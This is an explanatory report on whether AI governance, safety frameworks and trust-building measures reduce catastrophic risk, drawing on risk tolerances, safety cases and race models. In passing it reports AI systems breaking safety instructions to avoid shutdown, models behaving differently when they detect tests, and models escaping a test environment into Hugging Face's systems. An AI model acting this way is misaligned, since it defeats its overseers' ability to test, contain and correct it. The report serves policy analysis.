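# Effectiveness of Governance and Trust-Building Measures Against Catastrophic AI Risk

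## What the measures are and how their effect could be known

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have introduced many measures against AI disasters, including company safety policies, laws, outside testing, summits and talks between rival states. The major official reviews leave open whether responsible development, public institutions and trust can prevent a disaster or only make one look less likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, counted over 40 types of governance instrument. It found that these instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness; some have no measurement tools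 and others measure only inputs.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or of losses that cripple a society. The threshold for that scale varies widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that state laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. On deaths alone, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000, so a measure could reduce harms at the lower threshold but have no effect on those at the higher one.

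Most of the literature describes two main routes to harm on this scale. One is misuse, in which someone uses an AI model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computer systems that a society runs on. Bengio and colleagues recorded that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It is much less clear how such episodes could grow into a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*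 (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, describes the triggering conditions as insufficiently understood.

### Three families of measures

A governance measure is a rule, institution or internal company procedure meant to change how people develop or use AI. One internal measure is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. OpenAI's, for example, rules out deploying a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. Nine of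 the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Such conditions amount to a pause pledge, a developer's promise to stop training or releasing models if it cannot meet stated safety conditions.

Another family consists of public institutions: legislatures, regulators and state testing institutes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for instance, has signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Regulators and companies may both rely on independent evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices.

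Trust-building measures, such as disclosure, outside access, hotlines and inspections, give one party evidence about another's conduct or intentions. The World Internet Conference proposes that countries coordinate their checks on safety commitments so that outsiders can compare them and follow them over time. That would be verification, which means checking a claim of compliance against evidence that the party making the claim does not control. A company's own safety report does not qualify, even if it is candid. Trust-building affects risk indirectly, since evidence that a rival is holding back may let a company or a state hold back too, which would lower the risk.

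### The chain from adoption to reduced risk

These measures reduce catastrophic risk only if four things happen. Someone has to adopt the measure (*adoption*). Those it binds have to follow it (*compliance*). The safeguard it calls for, a technical or organisational barrier against a specific harm, has to work under real conditions (*safeguard performance*). And the probability of catastrophe across all actors and routes has to fall (*total risk*).

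Researchers who study regulation have long made similar distinctions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, has distinguished between compliance tests, which assess process, performance tests, which assess output, and function tests, which assess outcome. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD scheme that starts earlier, with inputs such as a programme's budget. The four-link chain adds a distinction between a barrier working where it is installed and a fall in the danger to everyone.

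An invented example shows how much those can differ. Suppose ten companies have models that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and people with bad intentions spread their attempts evenly across these companies. A new code requires a filter that blocks such requests.

- Eight companies sign. Coverage, the share of all actors able to cause the harm whom the measure binds, is 80%.
- Two of the eight never switch the filter on, so compliance among signatories is 75%.
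- Where it runs, the filter stops 90% of dangerous requests.

Multiplying these shows that the code stops 54% of attempts. But if half of the people whom a filter turned away go to one of the four unfiltered models and get what they wanted, the reduction drops to 27%. If all of them do, it drops to zero, even though the signatures, the compliance rate and the filter's test results are as good as before.

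Nor is weapons misuse the whole of the danger. Say it makes up half of total catastrophic risk and loss of control the other half. In symbols, the proportional fall in total risk is

R = c × f × s × (1 − d) × w

where c is coverage, f the share of signatories that comply, s the share of attempts the safeguard stops, d the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere, and w the share of total risk that comes by this route. With the numbers above, R = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 13.5%. (The formula assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous and that the code changes nothing else, which is generous.) If the companies treat the filter as a licence to release stronger models sooner, and the loss-of-control half grows by 27% as a result, the gain is gone. Whether 13.5% would be enough in the first place depends on risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker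 accepts.

The remedy depends on the cause of the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause: scientists have not agreed on an answer, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone already agrees on. A fine may get an organisation to follow agreed practices, but it is unlikely by itself to produce a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

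Safeguards that pass laboratory tests can also fail in real use. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. Even a good result can become outdated, since the next model may be able to do more. The United Nations (2026), announcing the Panel's findings, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

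Authors use "effectiveness" to describe different stages between a measure and its outcome. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme with 25 criteria, uses it for design and readiness before anyone has observed an outcome, and adds that a score is "not evidence that the policy caused an outcome". The World Internet Conference rated the "governance readiness" of 24 countries from publicly verifiable arrangements such as laws, institutions and standards. Both mostly measure adoption, so a country could earn full marks on either without having reduced any risk.

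### Why the effect is hard to measure

Saying that a measure reduced risk means comparing the world as it is with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the measure. In slides on evaluating regulation, Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, listed the counterfactual among the difficulties of judging a rule after the fact, along with measuring the actual reduction in risk and a lack of incentives to try. These difficulties are worse for AI catastrophe than for ordinary regulation, because an AI catastrophe has never happened.

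Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a package of measures would halve it to 0.5%. A decade with no catastrophe has a probability of about 90% without the package and 95% with it. Such a decade is only 1.05 times as likely if the package works, so it provides almost no evidence about whether it does. The record would favour the package by 20 to 1 only after about 600 years without a catastrophe, assuming the yearly chances stayed constant.

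So the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the measures work, and weak evidence that there is plenty of time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes some people as inferring from this absence a "temporal buffer" in which the science of mitigation can mature. The paper argues, however, that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone when information is incomplete and the risks are so lopsided. Waiting for proof is risky, but so is acting without it, since an early rule that does not work can become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

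When researchers can't count outcomes directly, they would normally use a control group, but there is no second world without safety frameworks to compare with ours. Comparing companies that have a framework with companies that don't could mislead, because more careful companies may be more likely to adopt one. Any difference between the groups would then reflect that carefulness as well as the policy. One developer's escaped model or stolen weights can also harm everyone, so no group is unaffected by what the others do.

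Comparing the years before and after a measure is no more reliable, because AI capabilities keep growing. If the annual risk would have risen from 1% to 4% without a law but rises only to 3% with it, the law has cut the risk by a quarter. The comparison would still make the law look like a failure, because the risk rose after it took effect.

That leaves near misses, which are more common than disasters. Aviation shows their uses and limits. Georgetown McDonough School of Business describes a study of one month's surveillance data from four airports with advanced ground monitoring. No aircraft collided with each other on a taxiway, but at John F. Kennedy International Airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions. An airline can read this record as proof that the system works or as a sign of where it is weak.

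How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. Safety professionals tend towards the second interpretation. Sandman explains in *Warning, or False Alarm?* that this can be sound for them because they already know roughly how many near misses go with each accident, so fewer near misses means fewer accidents. Nobody knows that ratio for AI, so fewer near misses there may not mean fewer accidents.

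In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate harm was limited, but Booth reported that many observers called it a "warning shot" because the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward was less alarmed. "Was this really running amok? No," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, because the agent did what its task asked and cheated to get there. Woodward objects to the word "rogue", but his objection doesn't change the fact that containment failed. The incident is decent evidence that one safeguard failed once, but it cannot show how often such safeguards fail or how near this failure came to a catastrophe.

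Better records would help in estimating how often incidents and near misses occur. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What each kind of evidence can test

No single method covers the whole chain for AI. For each kind of evidence, the table lists the links it bears on and its main weakness.

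| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of competition and inspection | Compliance and total risk, in principle | The answer follows from assumptions that the modeller chose |
| Experiments with people or simulated races | Compliance: how incentives and information change choices | Stakes are small and the setting is artificial |
| Expert forecasts | Total risk, with and without a measure | They are judgements, and no catastrophe exists to score them against |
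| History of other dangerous technologies | All four links, for those technologies | AI may differ in the respect that counted |
| Audits of company promises | Adoption, and compliance where records exist | Much of the relevant conduct is out of public view |
| Case reports of incidents | Compliance and safeguard performance in one event | One case gives no rate |
| Outside evaluation of models | Safeguard performance | Behaviour under test may differ from behaviour in use |
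| The diplomatic record | Adoption by states, sometimes compliance | A signed text may change nothing, and secret conduct leaves no record |

Most of the evidence from direct observation of AI is about whether measures have been adopted, because the documents are public and researchers can count them. Evidence about total risk comes from models and forecasts, which don't rely on direct observation, and from the historical record of other hazards.

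An audit can also show more conclusively that a framework failed than that it worked. If a company ignored its own framework, the framework did not reduce risk in the way it was supposed to, and no further research is needed on the later links in the causal chain. Even if the company kept every promise, the safeguards may not have held, or the danger may have moved to a competitor.

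## How much risk reduction would be enough

People often borrow numerical risk tolerances from aviation and nuclear power when arguing about AI. Applying them to AI requires some care, because each figure has its own unit (per flight hour, per reactor-year) and its own definition of harm.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to aircraft manufacturers, grades failures by severity. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

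The limit of less than one failure per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target for the whole aircraft of less than one accident in 10 million hours, divided among roughly 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a billion hours is 114,155 years of flying for a single plane. But a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and only just met the whole-aircraft target would still have about five accidents a year.

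US nuclear regulators worked without such figures for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes an early approach that relied on conservative assumptions about hypothetical accidents and did not quantify the remaining risk. A method for calculating the overall risk of the common reactor type appeared only in 1975, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made numerical goals a priority. Under the 1986 policy, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. Supporting engineering benchmarks say that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million, and that after core damage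 the containment should have at most a one-in-ten chance of failing.

The NRC uses these figures to judge its rules as a whole. In 1990 it decided not to make them licensing requirements because the uncertainties were too large. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

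The unit matters here too. If each of 100 reactors only just met the American core-damage benchmark, the fleet would have about a one in three chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years. A country can tolerate that risk because containment usually holds and engineers learn from the accident.

### No agreed limit for AI

AI developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger specified safeguards. A capability threshold is fairly easy to test, but it does not specify how likely harm is once a model crosses it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct alternative, the risk threshold, such as a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They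 consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds, but they do not propose a number for the acceptable level of risk.

Many developers consider only marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines differ from company to company. A moving baseline is a particular problem because small increases compound. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, no single increase looks alarming, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as it began.

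Campos and colleagues want risk tolerance stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario. They give the illustrative limit of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that adopted this limit would accept up to a 65% chance of such damage within ten years.

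In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes one in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The limit should be stricter for extinction than for a meltdown, but Russell's meltdown figure is already a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Russell also says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Multiplying the looser extinction limit by the smaller of these numbers, or the stricter limit by the larger, gives a present risk of about 0.1%, far below the 10% to 25% that the technology executives quoted in the same article give for catastrophe.

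*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, and that, based on expert assessments, current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than those standards allow. Noetel's figure of 4,000 and Russell's of a million differ because they use different safety standards and risk forecasts, so neither is a reliable measurement. But both put the gap in the thousands or more.

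There is more agreement about who should set the acceptable level of risk than about what that level should be. The Centre for Future Generations found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Campos and colleagues would give the task to regulators acting through democratic processes. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. But according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly determined an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Until one does, each developer implicitly sets its own tolerance through the safeguards it chooses to build, and outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

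### Safety cases

Even with an agreed limit, someone would have to show that a system stays below it. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim might be that releasing a model will not raise the chance of a specific harm above the limit. This claim is supported by others that are easier to check, either that the model cannot do the dangerous task or that it can but the safeguards would stop it. Reviewers then check whether any of these claims fail.

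Risk assessors normally multiply probability by severity, but this method runs into trouble with extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. The owner of a risk can usually stop adding safeguards when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, but this rule fails too, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite gain. A cap on probability alone, like the scenario limits of Campos and colleagues, avoids the infinity, but someone still has to choose the cap.

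Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 representative attempts without a failure. For once in a billion, they need about 3 billion. Aircraft engineers avoid this by designing systems so that a catastrophe requires several failures together, then combining the probabilities of those failures. The FAA treats a calculation that meets its numerical target as some evidence, "but not necessarily sufficient" evidence, and also expects engineering judgement and a defence of every assumption. The assumption that tests represent real use is among the hardest to defend for an AI model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

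### Repeated risk, coverage and layers

If a catastrophe has probability p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p) is the chance of getting through one year, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting through all n years.

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
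| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Suppose a society would accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in a century, which is far more lenient than Russell's figure. The yearly risk would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is a 200-fold reduction from a starting point of 2% a year. Halving the risk would be a remarkable achievement, but it would still leave a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. These figures assume that the risk stays constant for the whole century. If it is concentrated in a few years of transition, a smaller yearly reduction would be enough, provided it lasts through those years.

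Suppose five developers each carry an independent 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe. The total annual risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If four of them adopt excellent safeguards and cut their risk tenfold, to 0.1% each, the total falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.999⁴), or about 1.4%. That is only a 3.5-fold reduction, because the fifth developer still carries a 1% risk. Even if the other four eliminated their risk entirely, the total would still be 1%. If the four stayed at 0.1% and the fifth took advantage of their caution to race ahead, doubling its own risk to 2%, the total would be 2.4%, about half the original.

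Adding safeguards reduces risk much less when a single cause can defeat them all. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent. If a shared cause also defeats all three in 2% of cases, the joint failure rate is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001), or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times higher. A fourth such safeguard, vulnerable to the same cause, would lower the rate only to 2.0%, while halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to 1.1%.

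A single cause can defeat several AI safeguards at once. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. A model that can tell when it is being tested may pass every evaluation for that reason. To guard against shared causes, the FAA requires more than a low probability of catastrophe. No single failure may result in one, and manufacturers must also consider multiple failures from a common cause. In 1980, US nuclear advisers doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that large-scale fuel melting was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. They therefore wanted separate limits for preventing an accident and for containing one.

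### Six requirements

A strategy that was sufficient, rather than merely helpful, would need all of the following:

- *Size of effect*: total risk ends up below the chosen tolerance, which may take a reduction of a hundredfold or more.
- *Coverage*: the measure binds every actor able to cause the harm, or someone else can stop those it does not bind.
- *Timing*: it takes effect before the dangerous capability has spread.
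- *Independence*: no single cause defeats all the safeguards.
- *Detection*: breaches come to light while there is still time to act on them.
- *Power to stop*: somebody has the authority and the means to halt training or use, and would actually use them.

Timing matters because training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a trend in which the computation needed falls threefold annually. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². If the trend held, an unmonitored run could produce a model in a little over four years that would take a run just above the ban's threshold today. For that reason, the draft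 also restricts research into better training methods. Once a dangerous model exists, controls have to cover everyone who runs a copy, which is far more intrusive than monitoring the few places able to train one.

The chance of detecting a violation depends on how long it takes. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance each year of finding a secret project. A project that needs three years would escape detection 12.5% of the time, and one that needs six months would escape about 71% of the time. The same inspections could therefore be adequate for slow projects but not for fast ones.

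Companies' willingness to stop may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to trigger an immediate halt when a model crosses a risk threshold. But Russell told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" and cannot do it unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A pause pledge by one company is therefore weak, even if everyone there is sincere.

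### Ordinary regulation and resilience

Researchers disagree about which strategy would meet these requirements. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the right response is ordinary regulation and societal resilience. Resilience is the ability to absorb and recover from shocks, for example through better cyber defence and public health.

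"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society would have time to notice and correct problems, because a new capability has an effect only once people build products with it and organisations change how they work. In high-stakes fields, that has taken decades. The paper also separates intelligence from power. Even a very capable system has only the access that people give it, and engineers have long experience with audits, restricted permissions and fail-safes. The paper holds that the best defences against misuse often lie outside the model. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email provider can scan for fraud whoever wrote it. The paper also objects that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. This objection is serious because layers of defence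 add little protection if one failure can defeat them all.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period when AI systems can attack critical computer networks that other AI systems have not yet hardened. This argument is inconclusive for cyber attacks because defenders can use the same models.

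The reply is stronger for pathogens, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than an outbreak takes to spread. Slow adoption also offers little protection against an accident inside a developer's laboratory. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before any customer had adopted them. However, the limited damage fits the view that institutions can absorb such shocks.

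### Layered safeguards and a slower pace

A second group would keep developing frontier AI, but with several independent safeguards and no faster than those safeguards improve. Campos and colleagues give the most precise argument for this, though they present a method of risk management, not a plan for slowing down. They link a risk tolerance to measurements of the model's dangerous capability and of how well the safeguards work. For a given tolerance and level of capability, the safeguards must meet a minimum strength. They observe that frontier AI has few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice developers can mainly vary capability. A developer that can't strengthen its safeguards this year would therefore have to hold off on building the more capable model to stay within the tolerance.

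This approach is attractive because it resembles how nuclear power and aviation became safe, and because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how hard the problem is. It also leaves room for using AI systems to do safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that such a plan "might work" if developers were much more cautious than they are today, and that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially.

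They doubt whether it would be enough. Early systems able to do the research might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. A pause would also be limited by which countries took part. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. Layered safeguards also face a difficulty that they do not face in aviation. A capable AI system pursuing its own goal might, unlike metal fatigue, look for a way past the backup system, and its ability to do so would be a common cause of failure for every layer.

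### A verified halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. On that view, no filter, audit or liability rule would be enough, and the only adequate measure is not to build it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a halt would involve. They defend it from the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards of any other industry. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits large training runs, restricts the relevant research and checks compliance by tracking AI chips. Existing AI would stay in use. The restrictions might last decades, and the conditions for lifting them could include a years-long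 record of solving alignment problems, which concern getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use their own judgement to rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and a light-touch approach, close to the present one, as high-risk for loss of control and misuse.

On paper, the draft meets more of the six requirements than the alternatives do, but its supporters admit it has major drawbacks. It would forgo benefits, give governments tools they could abuse, and depend on political will that does not yet exist. It could also fail if a state ran a covert project or if someone found a new way to build AI with few chips. Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by saying that the present course could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, but that comparison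 is fair only if superintelligence is close.

Even if only one strategy would reduce the risk enough, it may still be a poor bet if it is unlikely to be adopted. Suppose the overall risk is 20%. A package of layered safeguards would cut it to 2% and has a 50% chance of adoption, while a halt would cut it to 0.2% and has a 5% chance. Campaigning for the package leaves an expected risk of 11%, compared with about 19% for the halt, though only the halt could bring the risk below 1%. But if the safeguards hardly work against superintelligence and cut the risk only to 18%, both campaigns leave an expected risk of about 19%. Barnett and Scher partly avoid this choice by first proposing an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to halt, which governments could build before agreeing on whether to use it.

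### The assumption that divides them

Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether people will still be able to notice and correct the failure when control over a highly capable AI system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they will, because AI systems gain power through slow adoption and people can withdraw that power. Supporters of layered safeguards and a slower pace think people could lose this ability, but that weaker systems will fail first in instructive ways, so people can use the extra time to build better safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares think methods that work on weaker systems will not work on one that can resist correction, and that people could not recover from the first failure of such a system.

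The tolerable level of yearly risk depends on whether serious AI failures are recoverable. If they are, AI can become safer the way aviation did, with lessons from each crash making the next less likely. But if the first serious failure is permanent, there is no chance to learn from it, so the yearly risk has to be tiny from the start.

Expert alarm doesn't by itself settle how much risk reduction would be enough. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on building superintelligence without more robust alignment: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." That contradicts the first position, but someone who wants a slower pace and someone who wants a halt could both agree with it. They disagree about whether more robust alignment would take a few careful years or decades, and whether anyone could tell that it had been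 achieved before building superintelligence.

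## Theory: models of competition, inspection and trust

Stuart Russell describes AI executives who want to "disarm" but cannot do it alone. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem for decades. They define a game by its players, the choices open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Such models are useful for working out which measures would change a company's choices and when a measure that sounds helpful would backfire, but they can't measure the risk from AI.

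### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

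A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same half point. The team gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay at complete safety.

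If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so weak teams take the most risk. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and, if it wins, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that people in a laboratory race also took more risks when they fell behind.

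If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. The weaker team would drop every precaution to win, since its rival's success is no better for it than a disaster. That would give it a score of 1.2, so the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, the highest that still lets it win, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the capabilities are 1.6 and 0.4, the leader would win even with complete safety, so it chooses that. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The first effect is larger when averaged over all possible pairs, so the overall risk is 42%, compared with 33% when each team knows only its own capability.

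The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and some variations on it.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, but enmity is half as high | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Same as the first, but safety costs half as much speed | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Same as the first, but with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
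| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Reducing the advantage of cutting corners lowers risk at least as much as halving the enmity does, and much more when each team knows only its own capability. Openness is not always harmful, even in this model, since full information is safer than private information in the last row, where skill matters little and cutting corners matters a lot.

### What transparency gives away

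The information in this model is about capability. Neither team sees the other's precautions, and neither could respond if it did, because each chooses only once. The result therefore supports caution about publishing technical progress, but not about letting outsiders audit a company's safeguards.

In practice it can be hard for a company to warn of a danger without also revealing its progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a company that finds a dangerous capability in its own AI and can warn the people who defend against it. The warning helps the defenders, but a rival may infer that the company has made progress and speed up. In the model, companies with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose.

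If a company's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when doing so reduces the expected accident risk, even after accounting for the chance of provoking its rival. This can stop being true once someone pays companies to report. Over part of the model's range, doubling a company's total return from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. Ding found that adding a confidential channel sharply reduces the chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate.

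*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) ext
ends the race model to two rival states and adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning, whereas in the original model the higher score always wins. By the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2, and an 88% chance at 20.

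When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, and public information is safer than private information because a state that learns it is far behind competes less. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public information is more dangerous than private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, where a small lead gives a 65% chance of winning. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. If so, openness about capabilities would be wise at first but could become dangerous later.

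Their example of the harm secrecy can do is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States wrongly believed it was far behind, so it built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case fits the theory, but it can't show how decisive the AI race is. Nobody has measured that, so these models don't settle whether a frontier developer should publish its capabilities today.

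### When trust is enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would develop AI responsibly if they expected others to do the same. The answer depends on the payoffs each company faces. The two tables below use invented payoffs, with company A's first in each pair.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the best result for a company is to rush while its rival is careful:

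| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the *assurance game*, also called the stag hunt, the best result is for both to be careful:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in what a company gets by rushing ahead of a careful rival, which is 4 in the first game and 2 in the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each instead of 3. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by rushing.

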